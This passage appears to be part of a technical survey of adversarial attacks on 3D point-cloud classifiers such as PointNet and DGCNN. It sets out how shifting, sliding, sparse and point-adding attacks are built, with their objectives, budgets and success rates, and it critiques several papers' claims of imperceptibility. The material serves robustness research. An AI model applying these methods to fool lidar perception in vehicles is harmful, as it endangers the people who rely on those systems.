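| Largest angle about each axis | 45° | 22.5° | 11.25° | 5.6° | 2.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, rotation only | 99.4% | 98.2% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Success, rotation and stretching | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 95.5% |

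In their paper's summary, Zhao and colleagues highlight a success rate above 95% "within an imperceptible rotation range" of 2.81°. Nearly all of that success depends on stretching the objects, which they measure by the largest relative change in any squared length. Among the objects that needed stretching at 2.8°, the average was 0.356, equivalent to making an object about 16% longer or 20% shorter in some direction. The largest value was 2.6, so one object became 1.9 times as long in some direction. A person might still recognise such objects, but the change is not imperceptible just because the angle is small.

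Training on rotated objects helps, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary objects. When Zhao and colleagues rotated every training object at random, PointNet's average accuracy on ordinary objects fell to 69.5%.

Researchers limit the distance between the original and changed point clouds for two different reasons, to keep the change unnoticed and to keep the correct label the same. A 90° rotation meets only the second aim, because it is obvious to anyone who sees it but doesn't change what the object is. A distance limit would exclude this rotation even when it causes the network to mislabel the object.

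### Sliding points along the surface

Sliding points along a surface preserves the shape but changes the density, which alone can fool a network, as Liu and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier. The Chamfer distance for such a change can also be very small. If a point moves 0.3 across a tabletop and stops 0.02 from another original point, its nearest-point distance is 0.02.

Researchers disagree about whether to let points slide along the surface. Wen and colleagues want the surface itself to change, because a defender could undo a mere redistribution of points by resampling the surface. In one version of their attack, they therefore keep only the part of each movement that is perpendicular to the surface, and penalise uneven spacing. Nampoothiry and colleagues remove the perpendicular part and keep the slide, because they consider points lifted off the surface unnatural-looking.

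Their method slides points along a flat plane tangent to the original surface, but real surfaces curve. On a bottle of radius 0.2, a point that moves sideways by 0.55, the limit they use, ends up 0.39 from the surface. This may partly explain why their Hausdorff distance is 0.23 while their Chamfer distance is only 0.0024.

Which attack appears least noticeable also depends on the measure. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, Nampoothiry and colleagues report an unevenness score of 0.012 for their attack and 0.288 for the earlier HiT-ADV. HiT-ADV does better on their curvature measure, scoring 0.47 compared with 1.23 for their attack.

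### Who would notice

Nearly all these papers call their changes imperceptible, and most support the claim with distances. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024), for example, reports six: Chamfer, Hausdorff, L2, earth mover's distance, and two based on the shape of the surface. All six are computed from coordinates, so a low value is evidence about human perception only if someone has shown that the distance correlates with what people notice.

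Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a small distance is enough to keep a change from being noticed. In a photograph, visible patterns hide faint noise. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge the shape mainly from depth and outline, and a few stray points make the outline look spiky. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which visitors to an art gallery preferred gently curved shapes to pointed ones. Wen and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for their preferences. But a preference for one cloud over another doesn't show that people would notice an alteration.

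*Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) comes closer to testing whether people can detect changes. Its researchers mixed altered clouds with clean ones and asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the samples had been modified. They concluded that their changes were hard to spot. The altered clouds were meant to plant a hidden trigger in a network's training data, so the result does not directly apply to changes that fool a trained network.

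It is also unclear who would inspect the cloud. In a self-driving car, it goes from the lidar to the network without anyone looking at it. An engineer might examine a stored scan after an accident, but would not normally have the unaltered version, which every distance in this section requires. A filter that removes outliers also works without the unaltered version. It checks whether a point lies far from its neighbours in the cloud it receives, so a change can be small by Chamfer distance and still be easy to filter out.

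### Budgets of 0.18 and 0.45

Many attacks limit the change to a preset maximum size, called a budget. Two L∞ budgets, 0.18 and 0.45, recur in tests of transfer, where an attack computed on one model is tried on another. Both come from Hamdi and colleagues, who chose 0.18 because it let their attack on DGCNN reach its maximum success. They describe 0.45 as "arbitrarily chosen" midway through the rest of their range, which ended at 0.75. Pang and colleagues adopted both values from earlier work. They acknowledge that an L∞ limit alone does not guarantee that a change is imperceptible, and they also penalize the Chamfer distance.

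Hamdi and colleagues attacked the test objects that Xiang and colleagues had selected and scaled to fit a ball of radius 1. The ball's diameter is 2, so a budget of 0.18 is 9% of the diameter and 0.45 is 22.5%. The budget limits each coordinate separately, so a point that uses all of it in all three coordinates moves 0.31 or 0.78, which is 16% or 39% of the diameter. For a car 4.5 metres long that just fits inside the ball, each point can move about 40 centimetres along each axis under the smaller budget and about a metre under the larger one.

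Both budgets are also large compared with the gaps between points. If 1,024 points were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, each would have a patch about 0.11 wide. Most objects have less surface area, so their points are closer together. Even the smaller budget therefore lets a point move past its neighbours. That budget is nine times the standard deviation of the random shifts in PointNet's training, and 3.6 times the largest limit in the experiments by Sun and colleagues described earlier.

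A budget limits how far an attack may move points, but the attack may move them much less. Nampoothiry and colleagues raised their budget from 0.55 to 1.0, which lets a point move from the centre of a unit ball to its edge. Their success rate on PointNet rose only from 99.86% to 99.95%, and the unevenness score stayed at 0.0121. They tested no budget below 0.55, which is already more than a quarter of the ball's diameter, though they take these results as a sign that small movements are enough.

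## Shifting points

A shifting attack moves existing points without adding or removing any. An attacker with full access to the model almost always succeeds this way. When Nampoothiry and colleagues compared eleven such attacks on ModelNet40, each one fooled PointNet and DGCNN on at least 96% of objects. Most research since 2018 has therefore tried to make the altered object look more plausible or to move fewer points.

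### A search for the smallest change

The attack by Xiang and colleagues, described earlier, minimises g(P′) + λ · D(P, P′), where g is how far the target class's score is below the highest score and D is the L2 norm of all the points' movements. The scores are logits, the values the network computes before converting them into probabilities. The ten-round search for the weight λ increases it after each success and decreases it after each failure.

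The attack succeeded against PointNet on all 2,250 pairs of object and target class. The L2 norm averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved no more than 0.03.

The attack seems to depend mostly on a few points. When Wen and colleagues repeated it and then deleted the most isolated 1% of the points, about ten per cloud, the success rate fell from 100% to 1.4%. The main weakness is probably these outliers rather than the choice of g. Because g drops to zero as soon as the target class scores highest, it leaves the cloud right on the boundary between two classes, where any small change can undo the attack. However, when they replaced g with a loss that keeps pushing the cloud toward the target class after that point, the success rate after deletion was still only 3.2%.

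### Three ways to scale a gradient step

Liu and colleagues used simpler attacks that follow the gradient for one or ten steps, without searching for the smallest change. They describe three ways to turn the gradient, which gives each point a direction and a strength, into distances. In the table, G is the gradient for the whole cloud and g_i is the part that belongs to point i. The last two columns show an example with ε = 0.05 and a cloud of two points, A with gradient (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B with gradient (0, 0.1, 0).

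| What the attacker normalises | Step | Distance A moves | Distance B moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate | ε · sign(G) | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| Each point | ε · g_i / \|g_i\| | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| The whole cloud | ε · G / ‖G‖ | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The fast gradient sign method moves each point by the same amount in every coordinate, so points can move in only a few directions. Normalising the gradient at each point lets the point move exactly along its own gradient, but points with little influence on the network's output move as far as points with a lot. Normalising the gradient over the whole cloud preserves these differences, so the most influential points move furthest and can become outliers.

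In preliminary tests, the choice made little difference to the success of the ten-step attacks, so Liu and colleagues focused on the last two. They ran these on the ModelNet40 objects that each network had classified correctly.

| Untargeted attack | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cloud, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Whole cloud, ten steps | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Each point, one step | 40.0% | 31.0% |
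| Each point, ten steps | 88.1% | 96.6% |

PointNet++ is harder to fool than PointNet with a one-step attack but easier to fool with a ten-step attack. A likely reason is that its groups of neighbouring points change as the points move, which matters less when the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step.

The sizes of the changes also give a rough estimate of how many points receive no gradient through PointNet's max pooling. If one step of 0.05 moved all 1,024 points, the L2 norm of the change would be 1.6. On the 16 easily distinguished classes, the one-step attack on PointNet had an average norm of only 1.2, which corresponds to moving about 580 points. The other 440 or so presumably had zero gradient.

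A targeted version of the ten-step attack, with ε raised from 1 to 5, made the network predict the chosen class 79.6% of the time on those 16 classes. Xiang and colleagues reached 100%, but they used a much longer search and different objects.

### Keeping points on the mesh

In the experiment on point spacing described earlier, Liu and colleagues ran the whole-cloud, ten-step attack but confined every point to its own mesh triangle. After each step they projected the moved point p′ onto the triangle's plane:

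p_proj = p′ − n [ n · (p′ − t) ],

where n is the triangle's unit normal and t is one of its corners. If the result lay outside the triangle, they moved it to the edge. Success fell from 90.1% to 26.0% on PointNet and from 96.4% to 24.5% on PointNet++.

The experiment only partly supports the conclusion that shifting attacks work mainly by lifting points off the surface, because it imposed two restrictions at once. Each point had to stay on the surface and also within its original triangle. The second restriction hardly matters on a tabletop made of two large triangles, but it leaves points almost no room to move on a round vase made of thousands of small ones.

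With larger steps (a higher ε), success levelled off at about 30% to 40% on both networks, so short steps alone do not explain the drop. The drop shows that rearranging points within their own triangles is a weak attack, not that an attacker has to make the surface bumpy. Later attacks that let points slide freely along a flat plane touching the surface succeed nearly every time.

In another variant, Liu and colleagues let points leave the surface instead of projecting them, but limited each one's movement to the average distance between neighbouring points. This little extra freedom was enough for the ten-step attack to fool PointNet on 77.0% of objects and PointNet++ on 91.2%.

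### Penalties for outliers and bumps

A scanned cloud has no mesh to project onto, so other attacks use only the points and add a penalty for implausible shapes.

*Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models* (Tsai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) addressed the outliers. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the attack keeps the structure of a Carlini–Wagner attack but replaces the L2 norm with two terms, the Chamfer distance to the original cloud and the average distance between points within each small neighbourhood of the altered cloud. A point that drifts away from the others raises the second term, so the attack pulls it back.

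Penalizing neighbour distances removes many stray points but leaves a rugged surface. In the earlier example of a point lifted off a flat patch, the curvature measure κ rises from 0 to 0.37, but the distance to the neighbours grows only from 0.05 to 0.054, so the penalty barely changes.

Wen and colleagues therefore built κ into their own attack, GeoA3. It minimises

−log(probability of the target class) + β · ( Chamfer + 0.1 · Hausdorff + curvature change ),

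where the curvature change is the measure based on κ. The first term never reaches zero, so the attack keeps raising the target's probability after it has taken the lead. A binary search sets β.

To test whether the result was harder to undo, they deleted the most isolated 1% of points from each altered cloud. They also scored bumpiness by measuring the average distance of each point's neighbours from the local tangent plane and taking the largest value in the cloud. All the attacks in the table are targeted attacks on PointNet that succeeded 100% of the time before the deletion.

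| Attack | Success after deletion | Bumpiness |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4% | 0.177 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.166 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.8% | 0.160 |
| GeoA3 | 83.5% | 0.097 |
| GeoA3 without the Chamfer term | 82.2% | 0.102 |
| GeoA3 without the curvature term | 53.9% | 0.106 |
| GeoA3 without the Hausdorff term | 24.5% | 0.159 |

The Hausdorff term contributes more than the curvature term in this test, although curvature is the new idea in GeoA3. Without the Hausdorff term, GeoA3 is hardly better than the attack by Tsai and colleagues. The curvature term becomes more important when the defender deletes more points. When the defender deleted 10% of the points, the full attack succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 6.6% without the Hausdorff term and 5.6% without the curvature term.

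In 82% of 1,500 comparisons, participants also judged the GeoA3 cloud to be closer to the original than the one by Xiang and colleagues.

An attack can pass these tests and still fail once the shape is resampled. If the altered points describe a different surface, new points sampled from that surface should fool the network too. Wen and colleagues tested this with the version of their attack that keeps only movements perpendicular to the surface, reconstructing a mesh from each altered cloud and sampling new points from it. The new clouds fooled PointNet 19.7% of the time, PointNet++ 11.2% and DGCNN 8.2%. The rates for the attack by Tsai and colleagues were lower, at 14.8%, 6.2% and 4.2%. Most of the effect of both attacks therefore depended on the exact positions of the points. Wen and colleagues also 3D-printed 15 of the objects that had survived resampling, and 11 of them still fooled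 PointNet after being scanned.

### Sliding in the tangent plane

A penalty discourages bumps but still allows them if the attack gains enough elsewhere. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, ruled out perpendicular movement instead. Their attack, SI-Adv, repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the surface normal n at each point p from its nearest neighbours q. The matrix Σ (q − p)(q − p)ᵀ records how far the neighbours spread in each direction, and n is the direction in which they spread least.
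2. Rotate and shift the coordinates separately for each point, so that two axes lie in the tangent plane and the third points along n.
3. Compute the gradient in these coordinates and set its third entry to zero.
4. Take a step, transform the points back and clip any coordinate that has moved beyond a fixed limit.

The change of coordinates makes this look more complicated than it is. Removing the third entry has the same effect as replacing the gradient g of each point with

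g − (g · n) n,

which subtracts the part perpendicular to the surface. The length of what remains also measures how sensitive the network is to that point. When Huang and colleagues moved only the most sensitive 30% of points, the accuracy of several networks fell by more than 40%.

SI-Adv re-estimates the planes after every step, which keeps points closer to curved surfaces. On the bottle in the earlier example, a single slide of 0.55 ends 0.39 from the surface, while ten slides of 0.055, each along a new tangent, end about 0.065 from it. In practice the error could be larger, because the attack estimates the later planes from points it has already moved. Clipping the coordinates separately can also push a point slightly out of its plane.

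In the comparison by Nampoothiry and colleagues, SI-Adv fooled PointNet on 99.3% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on 96.1%. An attack can therefore succeed without deliberately moving points perpendicular to the surface, as long as the points are not confined to their triangles.

The evidence is mixed on whether moving points along the tangent plane makes the changes smaller. *Eidos* (2024) tested the coordinate change from SI-Adv inside its own attack, with 100 steps of 0.06 and a limit on the L2 norm, and found that it added little. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared SI-Adv with a plain iterative gradient attack. SI-Adv had a smaller Chamfer distance on PointNet (0.00029 compared with 0.00090) but a larger one on a point transformer (0.00135 compared with 0.00075).

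### Smooth deformations and frequencies

The attacks so far can still move two neighbouring points in opposite directions, which roughens the surface. A smooth deformation moves neighbours together. For example, an attacker can choose a centre c and a push v, and move each point at distance r from c by

v · exp( −r² / 2σ² ),

where σ sets the width of the dent or bulge. If v is 0.05 long and σ is 0.1, the centre moves 0.05 and a neighbour 0.03 away moves 0.048. The surface bends, but the two points hardly move relative to each other.

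According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, HiT-ADV, from 2024, places deformations in regions with complex surfaces and sharp changes in curvature, where people are less likely to see them. A dent is harder to notice among the slats of a chair than in a flat tabletop, for example. Nampoothiry and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% for HiT-ADV on both PointNet and DGCNN. It also changed the spread of curvature least of the eleven attacks on both networks. HiT-ADV presumably hides deformations less well on a plain bottle or vase, which has few complex regions.

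Frequency offers a more general way to describe smooth and rough changes. Li and colleagues, whose paper is about a defence, link each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. They then treat the x, y and z coordinates as three signals on the resulting network of links. Any such signal h is a sum of fixed patterns, in the same way that a sound is a sum of pure tones. Its roughness is

Σ over linked pairs (h_i − h_j)² = Σ over patterns k of ω_k · ĥ_k²,

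where ĥ_k is the amount of pattern k in the signal and ω_k is the pattern's frequency. In a low-frequency pattern, neighbours have similar values. In a high-frequency pattern, they alternate.

Suppose four points lie in a row, each linked to the next. If all four move outwards by 0.01, the roughness of the movement is zero. If they alternate between 0.01 outwards and 0.01 inwards, each of the three links adds 0.02² to the roughness, for a total of 0.0012. The L2 norm is 0.02 in both cases, so a limit on that norm allows both changes or neither.

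Some attacks, such as GSDA and AOF, work in the frequency domain. They convert the points' coordinates into frequency components, alter these components and convert them back, so the attacker can choose which frequencies change.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers who want to go unnoticed will favour high-frequency changes. They reason that a limit on the Chamfer distance restricts the total size of the change, and that changes of a given size have a lower transport cost if they alternate rapidly from point to point, because neighbouring movements cancel out. But they calculate transport cost on the network of links, which differs from the earth mover's distance defined earlier. If every point moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches each point with its own old position. The earth mover's distance is then the sum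 of the distances moved, whether the movements are smooth or rough. The argument also conflicts with Wen and colleagues' view that roughness is what people notice.

Results for frequency attacks are mixed. In the comparison by Nampoothiry and colleagues, AOF fooled PointNet on every ModelNet40 object but scored worst of the eleven attacks on both curvature and spacing. *Eidos* tested the transform from GSDA in its own attack and again found that it added little.

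### Changing the topology

Curvature, tangent planes and spacing are local properties. Nampoothiry and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that networks also rely on topology, meaning features of the whole shape such as the number of separate parts, loops and enclosed hollows. They designed their attack, Topo-ADV, to alter these features while keeping the local geometry similar.

A set of points has no loops or hollows, so the attack uses persistent homology, which detects them at every scale. The method grows a ball around each point. As the balls overlap, separate parts merge, the points on a mug's handle form a loop, and the points on a bottle enclose a hollow. As the balls grow further, they fill in the loops and hollows. A feature's lifetime is the difference between the radius at which it appears and the radius at which it disappears. Features with long lifetimes usually belong to the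 object, while short-lived ones are usually accidents of sampling.

Topo-ADV minimises

10 · classification loss + 0.001 · topology loss + 5 · geometry loss.

The classification loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it keeps falling until the other class is slightly ahead. The geometry loss combines the Chamfer distance with penalties for changes in normals and curvature and for uneven movement between neighbours. The first part of the topology loss compares numerical summaries of all the lifetimes before and after the attack. The second part is the sum of the 50 longest lifetimes of each type, which the attack first tries to shorten and later tries to lengthen. Points may move only within the tangent plane, by at most 0.55.

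The attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on all of them, and it fooled both networks on every object in ScanObjectNN. However, there is little evidence that the topology loss contributed much to this. With the classification loss alone, the success rate on PointNet was already 99.19%. Adding the topology loss lowered it to 99.09%, and adding the geometry loss as well raised it to 99.86%. Nampoothiry and colleagues did not test the classification and geometry losses without the topology loss.

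The topology loss also appears to have a sign error. Its first part, the squared difference between the old and new summaries, is supposed to push them apart. But the attack minimises the total, and the term has a positive weight, so the formula as printed would keep the topology the same.

The attack did change the topology. Nampoothiry and colleagues measured how evenly the lifetimes are distributed, and the average shift was large for hollows (−1.49) but very small for separate parts (0.06) and loops (−0.03). They did not measure these shifts for the ten other attacks. Moving points in almost any way changes some lifetimes, so the shift for hollows may be a side effect of fooling the network.

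### Moving only a few points

All these attacks may move every point. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* instead makes the number of moved points part of what the attack minimises. It gives each point i a movement e_i and a switch a_i, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays:

p_i′ = p_i + a_i · e_i.

The attack then minimises

λ₁ · (number of switches set to 1) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + h(P′),

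where h is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, or zero once a rival has caught up. Finding the best set of switches is impractical, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations and a switch has no gradient. The attack therefore lets each a_i take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces the count with the sum of these values. It starts each switch at random very close to 0 or 1, follows the gradient for 250 steps and finally treats every switch that isn't exactly 0 as a 1.

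On ModelNet40, this untargeted attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of objects and moved an average of 36 points. About half of the chosen points were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. The random start had not favoured such points, so the gradient led the attack to them.

The paper also ran an untargeted version of the attack by Xiang and colleagues and counted 967 moved points. This count overstates the contrast, since most of those points barely move.

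Tang and colleagues argue that such methods choose points as if each one acted alone. Their attack, sparse and cooperative perturbation (SCP), is designed to find points whose combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. It first takes the 256 points with the largest gradients, then selects a subset using a test based on second derivatives. It moves only the points in that subset, using the method of Xiang and colleagues. The table shows their comparison of SCP with the minimal attack on ModelNet40.

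| Network | Minimal attack: success | Points moved | SCP: success | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.4% | 36 | 100% | 34 |
| DGCNN | 73.6% | 138 | 100% | 62 |
| Point transformer | 54.7% | 207 | 100% | 52 |
| Mamba3D | 73.3% | 74 | 100% | 49 |

The comparison gives SCP an advantage unrelated to how it selects points. SCP runs ten rounds of binary search with 500 steps each, or 5,000 steps per object, while the minimal attack used 250 steps and fixed weights. Some of the baseline figures are also uncertain. For DGCNN, the minimal attack's success rate is 62.2% with 107 points in its original paper, but 73.6% with 138 points in the comparison.

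Moving fewer points doesn't necessarily make the change smaller. Tang and colleagues attacked PointNet again, this time limiting how many points could move. The last column below gives the distance each point would move if all of them moved equally far.

| Points moved | Success | L2 norm | Distance per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.14 |
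| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.11 |
| about 34 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.09 |

Moving two points is enough to fool PointNet on most objects, but each has to move about a third of the ball's radius. The total movement hardly depends on how many points are moved. Even with 34 points, the L2 norm is larger than the average of 0.30 in the harder, targeted attack by Xiang and colleagues. SCP has a much smaller Chamfer distance than attacks that move every point, but this is partly because about 990 unmoved points contribute zero to the average.

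The same caution applies to the Hausdorff distances. For PointNet, Tang and colleagues list 0.0032 for SCP and 0.0188 for the minimal attack, which makes SCP look about six times better. The second figure matches the one in the original paper, which does not square its distances. The SCP figures make more sense as squares. In the two-point case, for example, the listed Hausdorff distance is 0.061, and its square root, 0.25, is much closer to the 0.32 that each point moved. If SCP's figures are squared, its farthest point is about 0.056 from the original cloud, three times as far as in the minimal attack.

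### Does the selection test find points that cooperate?

The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. It shows how the slope for one coordinate changes when another coordinate moves. Suppose SCP has already chosen some points and is considering one more. The Hessian for all of them has four blocks:

- A, for the points already chosen;
- C, for the candidate;
- B and its transpose Bᵀ, for the interaction between the candidate and the chosen points.

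SCP wants the whole matrix to be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards whichever way the points move. If A already has this property, the whole matrix has it exactly when the Schur complement

C − Bᵀ A⁻¹ B

is positive definite too. To see why, move the candidate by v and the chosen points by u. The curvature along this movement is uᵀAu + 2uᵀBv + vᵀCv. The choice of u that makes it smallest is −A⁻¹Bv, which leaves vᵀ(C − BᵀA⁻¹B)v. The test therefore checks whether the loss still curves upwards when the chosen points move in the way that counteracts this most. SCP accepts the candidate if the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement, which is the lowest curvature in any direction, is above −0.000001. The tiny allowance covers rounding errors.

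This takes much less computation than searching the full Hessian. On PointNet it took 12 seconds per object instead of 88, and both methods selected 34 points on average.

Tang and colleagues call a set of movements δ₁, …, δ_t cooperative if

L(P + α₁δ₁ + … + α_tδ_t) > α₁L(P + δ₁) + … + α_tL(P + δ_t),

where the α's are positive weights that add up to 1, and L is the loss that the attacker minimises. They state that this inequality holds wherever the loss is strictly convex, that is, curved upwards. But convexity implies the opposite. For the convex function x², the value halfway between 0 and 2 is 1, while the average of the values at the two ends is 2. This is Jensen's inequality, and for a strictly convex loss the sign has to be <.

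Reversing the inequality sign doesn't fix the argument. A lower loss is better for the attacker, so < is at least the more useful direction. But the inequality still compares a blend of weakened movements with an average of full ones, whereas Tang and colleagues describe cooperation as the full movements together achieving more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

A small example separates the two ideas. Let one number, u, describe the movement of the first point and another, v, the movement of the second, with the loss

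L(u, v) = (u − 1)² + (v − 1)² + c · u · v.

The loss starts at 2. Moving either point alone by 1 lowers it by 1, so without interaction, moving both by 1 would lower it by 2. The constant c controls the interaction between them, and the Schur complement is 2 − c²/2.

| c | Reduction when both points move | Relationship | Schur complement | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Independent | 2 | Accept |
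| −1 | 3 | Cooperative | 1.5 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | Counteractive | 1.5 | Accept |
| −3 | 5 | Strongly cooperative | −2.5 | Reject |

The independent pair gets the highest score. Because squaring c removes its sign, the test gives the same score to a pair whose points cooperate and a pair whose points work against each other. It rejects the pair that cooperates most. The same happens in the general formula, where the interaction block B can only reduce the Schur complement. The test therefore favours points that interact weakly, which is close to the opposite of what Tang and colleagues set out to find.

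They also counted cooperative pairs directly on PointNet. For each moved point, they checked which other points satisfied the inequality with > and which with <. Pairs with > were far more common, which they take as confirmation. But if the loss were strictly convex across the region containing these movements, no pair could satisfy the inequality with >. This suggests that either the loss is not convex over movements this large or they computed it with the opposite sign.

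None of this changes the reported success rates. An attack that moves about 34 points with large gradients and optimises them for 5,000 steps can fool PointNet on every object. But Tang and colleagues don't report running the same optimisation on 34 points chosen at random from the 256 candidates, or on the 34 with the largest gradients. One of these comparisons would be needed to show whether the Schur test contributes anything.

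## Adding points

An adding attack inserts new points and leaves the original ones in place. It is the digital counterpart of inducing a phantom return, or false reflection, in a lidar. Researchers have studied adding points less than shifting them, as *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) notes.

Adding points also requires a different search, because the gradient cannot be used to choose where in empty space a new point should start. If an attacker scattered points at random, many would probably get stuck where they raise none of PointNet's maxima and so have zero gradient.

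### Initialise and shift

Xiang and colleagues avoid the blind search by starting from points that already matter:

1. Find the object's critical points and place a copy on top of each.
2. Minimise g + λ · D by moving the copies, while the original points stay fixed.
3. Discard the copies that have barely moved. The rest are the added points.

A copy of an existing point does not change the global feature at first, but a small move can make it do so. In the earlier three-point cloud with the global feature (0.9, 0.8), a copy of A has the values (0.9, 0.1) and ties with A in the first channel. If the copy moves so that its first value rises to 0.93, the global feature also rises to 0.93 in that channel. If its first value falls instead, the channel stays at 0.9 because A is still there.

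The attack made the network predict the chosen class in all 2,250 cases, whether D was the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance. The averages given earlier, 88 added points with Hausdorff and 51 with Chamfer, include only added points that were critical in the altered cloud.

The two penalties leave different traces because they charge for distance differently. Suppose an attacker has 50 copies and can either move one of them 0.4 away from the object or move all 50 of them 0.1 away. With squared distances, as in this attack, the costs are:

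| Change | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| All 50 points move 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Hausdorff penalty depends only on the farthest point, so once one point is 0.1 away, the others can move just as far without increasing the penalty. This produces more points near the surface. The Chamfer penalty increases only slightly for a single distant point, so it tends to produce fewer points and more obvious strays. In the experiments, the farthest added point was 0.18 from the object with the Hausdorff penalty and 0.42 with the Chamfer penalty.

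### Clusters and small airplanes

Besides scattered points, which look like noise, Xiang and colleagues tried adding one to three compact shapes. They expected people to ignore a small, plausible object next to a larger one.

The starting positions for these shapes come from the target class. To make the network classify a bottle as a vase, the attacker takes eight vases and finds the 32 most important critical points of each, ranked by how many channels they supply. DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and sets isolated ones aside, then sorts these 256 points into clusters. The attacker keeps the one, two or three largest clusters, gives each 32 points, and inserts them into the bottle's cloud. The optimisation penalises the distance between the two points farthest apart in each cluster, and the cluster's distance from the bottle.

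In a second version, the attacker places airplanes at the centres of the clusters, each with 64 points and shrunk to three-tenths of its original size. Xiang and colleagues chose airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around an object. A penalty on changes to the airplane's shape replaces the penalty on cluster width.

| | One shape | Two shapes | Three shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters: success | 78.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
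| Clusters: success on the hardest pair of classes | 4% | 64% | 80% |
| Clusters: average width | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Airplanes: success | 54.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Airplanes: success on the hardest pair of classes | 8% | 20% | 56% |

The ball that holds the whole object is 2 wide, and a single cluster is 0.54 wide, more than a quarter of that. If the object were a car 4.5 metres long that just fit inside the ball, the cluster would be about 1.2 metres across. With three clusters, each would still be about 40 centimetres across.

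The clusters are not close to the object either, although they were meant to look like balls attached to it. With three clusters, the Chamfer measure, which uses squared distances, averaged 0.174. A typical added point was therefore about 0.42 from the object, or about 0.24 if 0.174 is the total for the three clusters.

When the attack added three airplanes, their shapes hardly had to change. The L2 norm of the change averaged 0.021, which is less than 0.003 per point if all 64 points moved equally. The position of the added points therefore seems to matter more than the object they depict. With one airplane, the norm was 0.55 and the attack failed almost half the time.

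A bottle surrounded by three airplanes may not be a fair test for a network that has to give one label to the whole cloud. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, call separate clusters unrealistic for this task and attach their additions to the object instead.

### Sticks

Their additions are thin sticks that grow out of the surface. Optimising the sticks directly is difficult because the step that spreads points along them has no usable gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore optimise only the tips and build the sticks afterwards:

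1. Choose the 100 points with the largest gradients and move them to raise the network's loss, by at most 0.5 in each coordinate.
2. Connect each moved point to the nearest place on a surface estimated from the cloud.
3. Spread points along these connecting lines, with more points on longer sticks.

This untargeted attack fooled PointNet on 93.8% of the ModelNet40 objects it had classified correctly, PointNet++ on 85.4% and DGCNN on 83.2%. Tang and colleagues list a lower figure for PointNet, 83.7% with 210 points. The same figures appear in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, which re-implemented the attack. For newer networks, Tang and colleagues list 61.6% on a point transformer and 74.9% on Mamba3D, with 500 points each.

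In the original attack, Liu and colleagues keep the total at 1,024 points by moving points from the object to the sticks, so strictly speaking they add none. They use farthest point sampling to choose which points stay, so the remaining ones still cover the object evenly.

The sticks are easy to see. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) left both sticks and clusters out of its comparison of attacks for this reason and tested only scattered points.

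### Limits on both number and distance

*Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) sets hard limits, rather than a penalty, on how many points the attacker may add and how far each may be from the nearest original point.

The attack copies the points with the largest gradients and moves the copies to increase the loss over 500 steps. If a copy goes beyond the distance limit, the attack pulls it back. Copies with zero gradient move in a random direction, which may bring them to a position where they affect the loss. The first steps are 0.1 long, about twice the average gap between neighbouring points, and later steps are shorter. With 100 points and a limit of 0.05, shrinking the steps raised the success rate on PointNet from 67.0% to 77.6%.

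The next table shows the untargeted success rates on ModelNet40.

| Limits | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points within 0.05 | 36.5% | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| 100 points within 0.05 | 77.6% | 52.5% | 29.3% |
| 25 points within 0.1 | 88.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| 100 points within 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.0% |

On PointNet, doubling the distance helped more than quadrupling the number of points, perhaps because extra points interfere with each other. Arya and colleagues observed that added points tend to spread out during the attack, because when two are close, one overshadows the other. Max pooling would produce this effect, since neighbouring points have similar values.

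Sticks fooled PointNet only 33.9% of the time under the same limits (100 points within 0.1 of the object), so their length probably explains much of their earlier success.

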